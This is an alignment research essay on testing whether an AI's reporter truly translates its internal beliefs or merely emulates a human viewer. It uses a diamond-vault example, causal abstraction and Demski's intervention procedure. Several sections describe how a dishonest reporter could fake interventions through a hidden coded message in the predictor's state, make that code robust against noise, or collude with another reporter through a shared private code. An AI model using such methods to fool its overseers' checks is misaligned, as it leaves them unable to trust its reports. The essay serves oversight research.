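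Christiano's version maps the state as it was before the change, whereas Beckers and Halpern rerun the human model from its background inputs. In Christiano's version, a repair can therefore expose emulation, provided the case started with misleading footage. Christiano found the approach appealing but couldn't see how to make it work. He wanted to learn f', f and c together, and saw no easy way to learn what a change does inside the AI's model except by using c* to carry the change over from the human model.

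### The small vault under intervention

With model B, the small vault has a natural pairing of interventions. Setting D' pairs with setting D to the same value, setting H' pairs with setting K, and setting both pairs with setting both. The two models can share their background inputs, which determine whether the diamond is there and whether somebody has hacked the camera.

The translating map passes in every case because it copies D' and H', and the picture follows the same rule in both models. The emulating map is wrong only in a hacked theft. The table shows how often that happens when a tester leaves each variable alone or sets it.

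| | H' left alone | do(H'=0): honest camera | do(H'=1): hacked camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| D' left alone | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| do(D'=1): diamond present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(D'=0): diamond removed | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the diamond raises the emulating map's error rate only from 0.001 to 0.01, because the camera usually has not been hacked and shows the empty pedestal. If the tester also prevents hacking, the error rate falls to 0, whereas if the tester also hacks the camera, it rises to 1. The translating map's error rate is 0 in all nine cells.

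Most of these interventions do little or nothing to separate the maps. Five of the nine give an error rate of exactly 0, and the most helpful ones stop the picture from depending on the diamond. Moving only the diamond in front of a working camera would never separate the maps, however often it was repeated, because the emulating map would track the diamond perfectly.

Interventions on the picture break the dependence as well. If somebody forces V'=0, the emulating map reports that the diamond is gone, although it is still there in 90 percent of cases. Under do(V'=1) the error rate is 0.1. But people can see the screen, and a person who knew that somebody had taped a photograph over it would stop relying on it, as would a map that emulated that person. People have no such clue when they can't see the hack.

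How much these errors count against the emulating map depends on how the tester combines them. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) allow coarse models to be only roughly right, as they think most scientific models are. One of their measures averages the error over the background inputs for each intervention, then takes the largest average across the allowed interventions. If we count only errors about the diamond, the emulating map has an error of 1 and the translating map has an error of 0. They also allow interventions on several variables at once, because setting one variable at a time sometimes can't distinguish two models. In the table, the largest error from setting a single variable is 0.1.

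*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a different practice for neural networks, in which testers measure how often the two routes agree over a distribution of interventions. If a tester picked one of the nine cells at random each time, the emulating map would be wrong in about 12 percent of tests. If hacked thefts were as rare in the test as they are in nature, the error rate would fall back to about one in a thousand, and the test would be hardly better than checking recorded cases.

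### When commuting rules out emulation

The argument that commuting excludes emulation needs three premises:

1. The pairing of interventions is fixed independently of the map under test.
2. The allowed interventions include tampering, and somebody can carry them out on the AI's model.
3. The mechanisms of the human model are known, and they are accurate enough for the translating map itself to pass.

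Suppose all three premises hold. By the second premise, the tester can hack the camera so that the screen shows a diamond, then either leave the diamond in place or remove it. By the first premise, these interventions pair with human interventions that set D=1 and D=0. A map that reads only the screen gives the same answer about the diamond in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them and cannot commute. By the third premise, the translating map does commute, so the criterion rejects emulation and keeps translation.

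This argument applies to any map that uses only the observations from the fine model, however well or badly it reasons from them. Outside the small vault, it needs only two allowed interventions that produce the same observations but whose human counterparts set some variable to different values. The argument also rules out the reporter that varies its answers at random. In tests with the diamond removed and the camera hacked, the human model always has D=0, but that reporter would still usually answer "present".

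The argument is weaker against mixtures. If there are a hundred ways to hack the camera and the tester tries ten, a map that reads the diamond's location during those ten hacks and relies on the screen during the other ninety would pass without being a translation. The second premise therefore has to cover the kinds of tampering that matter, including kinds no one has thought of.

The first two premises are enough to reject the emulating map, because an intervention that sets D=0 makes D equal 0 whatever the other mechanisms in the human model are. The third premise keeps the translating map from being rejected too. Without it, the criterion might reject every candidate map, and a tester who then picked the one with the smallest error could end up with either the translating or the emulating map.

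The first premise is easy to overlook because Beckers and Halpern derive the pairing from the map. That makes sense for someone who trusts the map and wants to test the coarse model, but here the map is in doubt. The pairing derived from the emulating map would count a photograph taped over the screen as a real diamond in front of an honest camera, and the emulating map's answer would be right by that standard. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) points out that Rubenstein and colleagues have to find the pairing, ω, separately. This is an advantage for a tester, provided that something other than the map determines which fine change counts as removing the diamond.

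As for the second premise, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) notes that people can measure and set a neural network's internal values exactly, which they can't do with the weather or a brain. But setting H' also requires knowing which of those values represent the hack. Training a second model to detect a concept in the values is not enough, because the concept can be detectable in a part of the network that has no effect on the network's behavior.

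Existing work on neural networks mostly takes the human's model as given. According to *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the researcher supplies the high-level causal model, or a hypothesis about how it lines up with the network, and then tests it or trains the network to fit it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that researchers typically need a full specification of the high-level model before they start. This is reasonable when the high-level model is a short algorithm that the researcher wrote down, but less so when it is the model a person uses to think about vaults, cameras and thieves.

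A correct translation can fail this test. Person A's model has no variable for tampering, so if a tester removes the diamond and hacks the camera, the closest intervention in the model is do(D=0). The model then predicts that the screen will show an empty pedestal. The translating map correctly reports that the diamond is gone and that the screen shows a diamond. This contradicts the model's prediction, so the map fails the test.

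## Which fine-grained change counts as removing the diamond

A thief who carries the diamond out of the vault has clearly removed it, but to apply the interventional criterion, we must specify which change to which variable of the fine model counts as removing it. The argument against emulation assumed that this specification comes from something other than the map under test. Without that assumption, a map that misses every hacked theft can satisfy the criterion.

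### Moving the diamond into the camera

Person A's model contains only D and V, with the mechanism V = D. The emulating map described so far computes both from the screen, so it fails if somebody tapes a photograph over the screen. A new map can fix this by computing D from the camera signal, S', and V from the screen, V'. While nobody interferes with the screen, the signal and picture are equal, so the new map gives the same answers as the old one. It still returns "present" when the diamond is gone and somebody has hacked the camera, but each human variable now has its own fine variable.

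If the pairing follows the map, setting S' counts as setting D, and setting V' counts as setting V. Under do(S'=0), the screen shows an empty pedestal and the map returns D = 0 and V = 0, which matches do(D=0) in A's model. Under do(V'=0), the signal doesn't change, so the map returns V = 0 and an unchanged D, which matches do(V=0) in A's model. Setting either variable to 1, or setting both at once, works the same way. This relocated map therefore commutes under every intervention on its cells. It also satisfies constructive abstraction, the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, with D' and H' left over.

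The only remaining discrepancy is in the prior. The signal shows a diamond in 90.1 percent of cases, while person A gives the diamond a probability of 0.9. A person who had learned by watching the screen how often the diamond is there would have a prior of 0.901, and the match would be exact. The version of the test that compares individual cases does not use the prior, and it can use "take the larger of D' and H'" as its map between background inputs.

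Under the relocated map, D' belongs to no cell, so a pairing derived from the map treats do(D'=0) as doing nothing, even though it empties the screen 99 times in 100. A tester will want to object that do(D'=0) is what really removes the diamond. Defending the map would require excluding do(D'=0) from the allowed interventions, which looks like cheating. But the translating map required the same exclusion for do(S'=1), and the definitions give no reason to allow one exclusion and forbid the other.

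Person B's model is harder to match, because it has a variable for tampering, K, and the mechanism V = max(D, K). A map that reads D from S' must also read K from some variable. It can't use H', because hacking the camera changes the signal and hence D, whereas tampering in B's model doesn't affect the diamond. But suppose the screen can also fail by freezing on an old picture of the diamond. Let F' = 1 when this happens, with probability 0.01 and independently of everything else, so that V' = max(S', F'). The relocated map can now read K from F', and it commutes again. The translating map also commutes if it counts both the hack and the frozen screen as tampering.

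| | Translating map | Relocated map |
|---|---|---|
| Reads D from | D' | S' |
| Reads K from | max(H', F') | F' |
| Reads V from | V' | V' |
| Probability that D = 1 | 0.9 | 0.901 |
| Probability that K = 1 | 0.0199 | 0.01 |
| Probability that V = 1 | 0.90199 | 0.90199 |
| Report of a hacked theft with a working screen | gone, tampering | present, no tampering |

The two maps require slightly different priors, but under both sets a diamond appears on the screen equally often. Someone who had only watched the screen could not tell which set was right.

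Strictly speaking, the relocated map now emulates somebody who watches the camera's output directly, rather than the person at the screen. If the screen freezes during an ordinary theft, the map correctly reports that the diamond is gone. It still makes the mistakes that somebody watching the camera's output would make.

The trick also works for longer chains. Between a diamond and a person's eye there may be a lens, a sensor, a cable, a decoder and a screen, each with a possible fault that shows a diamond that is not there. We can cut the chain at any link that still has a possible fault after it, then read D from the state of the chain at the cut and K from all the later faults. This map commutes with every intervention on its own cells. A chain with n possible faults allows n such maps, and only the one that cuts at the diamond itself is a translation.

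### Learning the pairing

One could try to learn the pairing instead of stipulating it. For Christiano, this meant learning f', the effect of each change inside the AI's model, and the only easy way he saw to do that was to use c* to carry changes over from the human model.

In the vault example, we would carry a change in the human model over to the AI's model by starting from a fine state in which the diamond is present and the camera is hacked. Applying c* gives a human state in which the diamond is present. We then remove the diamond in the human model and look for a fine state that c* maps to the result. Any state with an empty pedestal on the screen will do, including one in which the diamond is still in place and somebody has cleared it from the camera signal. If f' always picks its states this way, c* commutes with it by construction. The training data would not rule out this f',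 because it never showed what removing the diamond does inside the AI's model.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A neural network has many more places to put a variable than a four-variable vault does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves under fairly weak assumptions that a tester can find any algorithm in any network that solves the same task.

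Their setting is the usual one for testing causal abstraction in neural networks. Testers usually pass each layer's activations through an invertible function, the alignment map, and assign separate coordinates of the result to the algorithm's variables, rather than matching each variable to a single neuron. To intervene on a variable, they run the network on a second input, copy that variable's coordinates into the first run, invert the alignment map and let the network finish. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The share of trials in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. The alignment map determines both where a variable is and what counts as setting it, much as the relocated map did.

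The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has neurons in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
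- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The rough reason is that every layer still determines the input, so anything the algorithm computes from the input is also a function of the layer's activations. An unrestricted alignment map can place that quantity in one coordinate and everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of coordinates to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, since the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. This works even if the network did not use the variable for anything before the swap.

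The theorem establishes only that such an alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. In one task, a small network receives four lists of numbers and must determine whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. With a flexible alignment map, an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately reached an accuracy of over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights. In the second task, a language model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must name Juana. The algorithm's one inner variable is the order in which the names appear. The accuracy was about 100 percent on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after training, only models with at least 160 million parameters could do the task.

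A network with random weights has not learned who gave a mango to whom. The alignment map, which the researchers trained on the algorithm's answers, most likely computed those answers itself. Two results suggest limits to what a map can do alone. An algorithm that copies the first list in the matching task stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. In the mango task, alignments learned with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. A tester who can try a map on new kinds of cases therefore has some protection, and restricting the map, for instance to linear functions, may give more.

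The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the vault. People cannot predict the footage from the action sequence, so the human model and the predictor would disagree even without interventions, which violates the fifth assumption. But the flexible alignments still succeeded on the untrained language models, which violate that assumption too.

Logicians have a more general version of the problem. In it, a person's answers are a set of sentences and the AI's internal states are a collection of objects. An interpretation specifies which object each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences is true of some collection under some interpretation, and relabelling the objects carries that interpretation over to any other collection of the same size. So if the AI has enough internal states and nothing else constrains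 the interpretation, almost any consistent set of answers is true under some interpretation. Even "the diamond is in the vault" can be true during a hacked theft if "diamond" refers to, for example, the camera signal.

Adding more sentences eliminates dictionaries that fit by accident, but not a procedure that works out what the person would say and then builds a dictionary to make it true. Interventions also add sentences, such as "if somebody removed the diamond, the pedestal would look empty". The dictionary then has to interpret "removed" as well, and leaving open which fine-grained change is paired with that word amounts to leaving it uninterpreted.

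### Experiments that cannot fail

The same freedom causes trouble in ordinary science. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) presents it as a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

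On his first attempt, Omar changes both distributions without fixing B at 5, so Sofia asks him to try again. On the second, B is 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. On the third, B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia declares her prediction correct.

Her prediction could not have been wrong, because she counts an action as the intervention only if the result matches her prediction. Somebody who thought that B causes A could defend that belief in the same way. On Omar's original data, they would predict that setting B to 5 moves the average of A to 2.5, and would dismiss Omar's third attempt as an intervention on both variables. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this way of interpreting actions, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment.

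The reading is hard to avoid because it follows from four conditions that look reasonable:

1. An action that produces the same distribution as an intervention counts as that intervention.
2. One action never counts as two interventions with different effects.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

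Jørgensen and colleagues show that any reading that meets all four conditions agrees with Sofia's for every action that changes the distribution. Making a causal model testable requires dropping one of the conditions.

Dropping the second allows Omar's second attempt to count as setting B to 5, whatever else it did. The attempt then refutes Sofia's model, even if she is right that A causes B. Another option is to count only the simplest action that has the required effect. If a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week and they also take up hard exercise, the results no longer show what smoking does to the heart. This rule excludes that case, because the exercise wasn't part of the simplest way to start smoking. But the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model. In the vault, do(D'=0) and do(S'=0) each set one variable, though feeding the camera line a picture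 of an empty pedestal may well be physically easier than breaking in.

Someone defending the relocated map could behave just like Sofia. If the tester took the diamond from behind a hacked camera and the map returned "present", the defender would say that the tester had not carried out do(D=0). If the tester cleared the signal instead, the defender would agree that the diamond was gone.

Jørgensen and colleagues also see an infinite regress in causal abstraction generally. Even with a pairing between the two models, somebody must say which actions in the world count as an intervention in the finer model. They could use a still finer model to specify those actions, but would then have to say which actions count as interventions in that one. Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for artificial neural networks, because the network itself is a causal model that somebody built, and setting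 a neuron's activation is unambiguous. For an AI, the regress therefore stops at the activations, but relating those activations to human concepts still requires a pairing.

### When one intervention has several versions

Even if we agree which variable is the diamond, "removing the diamond" may cover changes with different effects. The standard example is again the total cholesterol model, which Jørgensen and colleagues credit to Spirtes and Scheines (2004) and illustrate with stylised numbers. LDL and HDL, the two kinds of cholesterol, each vary around 0 with variance 1, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Someone who records only total cholesterol finds that the average score at a total of t is t/2. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5.

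Raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. The prediction is right if each rises by 0.5. The experiment that raises LDL refutes the model, even if the experimenter doesn't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. But a defender who reasons like Sofia can still save the model by saying that the diet must also have acted on the heart directly.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from the abstract invariance condition, which the total violates. Under this condition, a coarse model may merge two fine values only if they have the same downstream effects. Useful summaries often violate it, so Xia and Bareinboim propose treating a coarse intervention as a random draw from its fine versions. Each version is drawn with the probability it would naturally have, given the causes of the variable.

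In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and one expensive plan. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan and 0.1 under the second. Of the customers with a cheap plan, 80 percent have the first plan at the first company and 20 percent have it at the second. "Give this customer a cheap plan" therefore leads to a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. In the fine model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. The coarse model also needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim, because the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer gets.

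This makes the coarse intervention well defined, which is necessary for estimating effects from data. It is less suitable for catching an emulating map. In the small vault, the natural mixture for "remove the diamond" is 99% open theft and 1% hidden theft, so the hidden thefts, which matter most, barely affect the average. The mixture also depends on who removes the diamond, as it depended on the company, so a search for reassuring footage would change what "removing the diamond" does to the picture. A tester is better off treating open and hidden theft as separate interventions and requiring the right answer for each.

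### Limits that come from context

Two of the researchers who described the circularity have since argued against tightening the definition of abstraction until only sensible pairings remain. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to ask when a group of agents behaves like a single agent. Their definition requires only that the pairing be built from separate pairings for each group of fine variables. They believe any further limits should come from the particular application.

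Their own example shows how that can work. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. The interventions change citizens' preferences, and a neural network learns which change in a country's preferences corresponds to each intervention. They assume that the interventions alter only one of the two quantities that determine a country's behaviour, which they can justify for one of the voting rules. Under that rule, the learned pairing had 95 percent less error than a forecast that ignores the interventions, and under median voting it had 89 percent less. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it did 9 percent worse than the forecast, so a learned pairing can fail, at least when its designers have limited it in advance.

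This seems right as a view about definitions, since no formal condition considered so far distinguishes the diamond from the signal. But in the voting example, a bad pairing leads to visibly bad predictions, because pollution levels appear in both models and anyone can check them. The vault has no such check, because the two models share only the picture, and the relocated map gets the picture right.

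Testers can still get a pairing from context if they stage the removal themselves. They know the diamond is gone because they took it, and they can look for what changed in the AI's model. Taking it in front of a working camera does not help much, because D', S' and V' all change together and the event fits either map. Freezing the screen first does not help either, because the signal still goes to 0 and the relocated map gives the correct answer, "gone". The testers have to hack the camera or put a convincing fake on the pedestal, so that every later link in the chain keeps showing a diamond. Then only the variable for the diamond itself changes, and a map that reads D from any later link gives the wrong answer.

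## Carrying out the interventions inside an AI

When testers hack a camera and remove the diamond, they can use only tricks they understand. They can't stage tampering that comes from a plan a search procedure found and nobody can follow, though this may be the kind that matters most. The argument against emulation avoided this limit through the assumption that somebody can set D' and H' directly in the AI's model. That takes one line of code in a four-variable vault, but it isn't obvious what one would have to change in a trained AI.

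### The world, the depicted world and the computation

A tester might intervene on the world, on the world as represented in the AI's model, or on the AI's computation. The interventional criterion concerns the represented world, because that is what the map has to translate. But testers can change the represented world only by changing the actual world or the computation, and neither method is reliable.

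Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) gives an example of the problem with intervening on the world. A predictor has seen somebody push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere, so it expects the last domino to fall. If somebody instead held the last domino up, the predictor would have the same evidence and still expect it to fall. Demski uses the example against a counterfactual reading of Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, but it also applies to testing maps. A translating map would report that the domino fell, because that is what happens in the predictor's model. A tester who compared the report with the world would mistake the predictor's error for a fault in the map.

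The same can happen in the vault. If neither the footage nor the action sequence contains evidence of the theft, D' stays at 1 and the correct translation is "present". A staged theft therefore tests the map only if the AI has such evidence. Unlike the domino predictor, an AI that answers weather questions in an example from Friedl and colleagues does get evidence that something has changed. It learns that its wind gauge has jammed, so it stops relying on the "no wind" reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

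Testers could use the AI's inputs to describe a hidden theft, for example with an action sequence in which a robot arm takes the diamond while the camera plays a recording. But this method can only put the AI into states that some input produces. The testers also have to know which inputs describe a hidden theft, so they are again limited to tricks they understand.

A tester can overwrite any number inside a neural network, but whether this counts as an intervention in the depicted world depends on how the program uses its model. Demski observes that changing the stored air pressure at one point in a hurricane simulation has knock-on effects much like those in a real hurricane. A program that samples forwards from a causal network has the same property, because it draws each variable after its causes. If a tester overwrites D' with 0 before the program computes S', the result is exactly do(D'=0).

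Another program might use the same network to reason backwards from evidence. Demski's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from a complete guess and keep revising it. Suppose the screen in the small vault shows a diamond, so the program holds V' at 1. It starts with D' = 1 and H' = 0, then alternates between redrawing H' given the current D' and redrawing D' given the current H'. In the long run, it visits each combination of D' and H' in proportion to its probability given the picture.

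Now a tester overwrites D' with 0. When the program next redraws H', it sets H' to 1, because with D' at 0 only a hack can explain the diamond on the screen. When it then redraws D', that value returns to 1 with probability 0.9, because a hacked camera could show a diamond whether or not one is there. In the real vault, removing the diamond would neither hack the camera nor be followed by the diamond's return.

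Holding D' at 0 for the whole run doesn't help. The program then settles on H' = 1 with certainty, whereas under do(D'=0) the probability of a hack is still 0.01 and the picture usually changes. Overwriting the number had the same effect as observing that the diamond was gone. Demski calls this way of using a model "reasoning", and in it the order of computation no longer matches the order of causes.

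A predictor has to reason in this sense whenever it infers hidden facts from footage. A late layer of a neural network may well represent an early event, even though the layers run in a fixed order. The tester therefore needs the predictor's own prediction of what would happen if the diamond were gone. To get it, the tester would have to understand the predictor's beliefs, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

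### Letting the reporter choose the change

Demski's way around this is to use the reporter to make the change as well as to answer questions. The Alignment Research Center, which awarded the idea a prize, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Take a case and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a new answer A, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "no".
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer A to Q.
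4. Rerun the parts of the predictor's computation that come after the change.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, without telling it that anything has changed.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers fit together, and penalise the reporter if they don't.

Demski doesn't treat the human model as a gold standard, since the aim is to learn things that people don't know. Demski would penalize a reporter for an implausible story without rejecting the reporter outright, and would average the penalty over the causal models that people consider possible.

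The advantage of this procedure is that the person knows the diamond is gone, because they specified it. Ordinary labels come from somebody who has only seen the footage, so an emulating reporter can predict them from the same footage. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer of the new footage will leave out what the person knows. The operator who robbed the vault to produce better labels also knew something that viewers didn't, but could use only tricks that a person might think of. In this procedure, nobody needs to understand how the theft works, because the predictor's state supplies the details.

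Some requests distinguish translation from emulation much better than others. If a person asks an emulating reporter in the small vault for a state in which the diamond is gone, clearing the picture satisfies the request. The reporter then answers that the diamond is gone and that the screen shows an empty pedestal, and these answers are consistent. A better request is for a state in which the diamond is gone but the screen still shows one. The emulating map computes both answers from V', so no state satisfies this request. With a translating reporter, setting D' to 0 and H' to 1 satisfies it.

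Even this request doesn't detect the relocated map, which reads the diamond from the camera signal and tampering from a frozen screen. The map can satisfy the request with two changes, clearing the signal and freezing the screen, and the translating reporter also made two. It then reports a theft, tampering and a diamond on the screen, and a person would find nothing wrong with that report. The person knows only which answer they requested, because the reporter under test determines what counts as removing the diamond. The argument against emulation needed a pairing that was independent of the map.

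### Scattered facts and hidden markers

The Alignment Research Center describes two ways the procedure can fail. The first can affect even a perfectly honest reporter. The procedure works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables in the predictor, a restriction known as locality. But a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in an internal language and store each claim wherever there was room. A claim's location could then depend on which facts the predictor processed first, or on unimportant details.

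A translating reporter would have to search such a list for everything that bears on the diamond. One entry might say that the diamond is on the pedestal, another that the pedestal's scale reads 40 grams, and a third that a guard has just seen the diamond. Changing only the first entry could flip the reporter's answer but make the predictor's picture of the vault contradictory. The reporter's later answers might then look incoherent, and the person would penalise an honest reporter for a badly made change.

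In the second counterexample, the reporter fakes the intervention. It checks one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter emulates a person who has watched the footage. If somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for the counterfactual the tester requested. It then emulates a person who watches the footage and answers questions about that counterfactual.

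A search for the smallest change that makes this reporter answer "gone" will write the message, because specifying one of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its new answer takes only 11 bits, while a realistic theft could involve changes throughout the predictor's state. All the later answers come from one simulated person with a consistent story, so they pass every check even though the diamond in the predictor's model never moved.

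Demski had found essentially the same counterexample and noted that such a reporter would look suspicious because it always reads the same place. That could make it detectable, but a more elaborate reporter could spread the message across several places or vary its location.

### Trying to destroy the message

One repair is to add a little random noise to the predictor's state after the change, to try to scramble any message. The tester then checks whether noise alters the reporter's answers more often in changed cases than in ordinary ones. However, a reporter can protect a message by repeating it. If the noise flips each stored bit with probability 0.1, and the reporter stores 15 copies of each of the 11 bits and takes a majority vote, the whole message survives more than 99.9 percent of the time. Noise may even disrupt an honest reporter more, because its answers depend on the details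 that the noise changes. A message could also include a description of the original state, which would help a dishonest reporter keep its answers steady.

Repeating the message increases the number of places it occupies from 11 to 165, so a tester could penalize the reporter for each place it changes. This works if a real removal needs fewer changes than a robust message does. If the predictor scatters its facts across many places, a real removal might need thousands of changes, and the message would still incur the smaller penalty.

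Another approach is to train several reporters and have one make the change while another answers the questions. The second reporter has no access to the first one's code. If the answers are inconsistent, the tester can't tell which reporter is responsible and has to penalise both, but over many pairings this should still favour reporters that translate. However, reporters with similar training might develop the same code or learn to decode each other's.

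The tester could also have one reporter make the change, compress the predictor's state, and then have another reporter answer questions. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and a contestant known only as "P", proposed to the Alignment Research Center a compressor that keeps what is needed to answer questions but discards what is needed to reconstruct the footage. Such a compressor might discard any message from the first reporter to the second as irrelevant. But the reporters could hide the message in changes that affect the prediction, which the compressor would probably keep. Because the tester can only penalise the two reporters together, training would also favour pairs that managed to communicate.

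The compressor itself might also emulate people, by working out what a person would believe from the footage and storing an efficient summary of that belief, including any errors. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is always feasible, because the most naive version has to enumerate every possible world. It expects that in practice the best compressor will do something like translation in some places and something like imitation in others.

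### How likely is a fake intervention?

These counterexamples defeat the repairs under the Center's worst-case standard, but they don't establish how often training would produce a reporter with a secret code. Recent work on neural networks provides some indirect evidence, because researchers face a similar problem when they intervene on activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers.

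In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention push networks into states they don't enter naturally. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

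One constructed example is a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding up the outputs of three units. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes to a B input. The network answers A, as expected, for both B inputs tested, but for one of them the entire score comes from the third unit. That answer therefore gives no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

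Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behaved as before on them. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in a network's activations to swap to change one variable. In one task, the variable was whether a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" or "she".

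When the search ran on a model with planted pathways, it usually found them. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of successful interventions on the pronoun task got most of their effect from the pathways. The share was about 6 to 25 percent for a fourth kind, which kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the results varied much more between models, and the smallest model mostly did not use the planted pathways.

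But in models that Liu and Chen had not modified, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Their check would probably have detected this kind of pathway, since it caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when they had planted one. But it caught at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed within its normal range, so pathways of that kind could be common and undetected. One possible exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of the few successes on the verb task showed signs of a hidden pathway when Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

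A coded message in the predictor's state would be a hidden pathway that the reporter can use. The experiments suggest that an optimiser will often exploit such a pathway if one exists, but that ordinary training creates few that are easy to see. Demski's procedure might create such pathways, because it rewards a reporter for making small changes and then giving consistent answers. The risk seems lower if developers train the reporter by other means and use the procedure only as a final audit, discarding any reporter that fails. Training would then not specifically reward developing a code, though a relocated map could still pass the audit.

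### Editing a description and rerunning the model

The closest recent counterpart to Demski's proposal is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which trains two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, writes an English description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The pair is rewarded for accurate recovery. In the evaluated versions, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

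The reconstructor also lets a researcher specify an intervention by editing text. The researcher edits the description, reconstructs one activation from the original text and another from the edited text, subtracts the first from the second, and adds the result to the model's actual activation. The model then continues from the changed activation. This method doesn't require searching for the smallest change that would flip an answer, as Demski's procedure does.

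Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet that began with a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the end of the first line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". One explanation they suggest is that the plan is spread over several positions in the text, which would be a mild case of the scattered facts in the Alignment Research Center's first counterexample.

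In another experiment, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. They interpret this as a change in what the model perceived the rewards to be. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt in which even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The sampling program had a similar ambiguity, since overwriting D' amounted to giving it information.

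The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, because their training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by starting both models on ordinary summaries and penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for a code in one publicly released pair by having an unrelated model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. Rewording worsened the reconstruction by only 2.1 percent as much as substituting a description of some other activation, so the pair wasn't relying on peculiarities of wording. The test would miss a code that depended on which claims the verbalizer makes, because rewording preserves those claims.

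Denamganaï also found that the reconstructor often failed to detect a single false claim. With the reconstructor as the judge, the correct description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It won only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, against fluent descriptions that differed in a single false claim. Guessing would give 50 percent. Demski's procedure depends on such small differences because it changes one answer at a time. The false claims were also about the text of the conversation, which is easier to check than what a model believes or plans.

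To complete the procedure, testers would need to ask open-ended questions about the changed state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models to do something close to this. An oracle receives another model's activations and a question in plain English. It can find information that the text doesn't contain, such as a secret word that the other model was trained never to say. An oracle could therefore serve as the reporter in Demski's last two steps.

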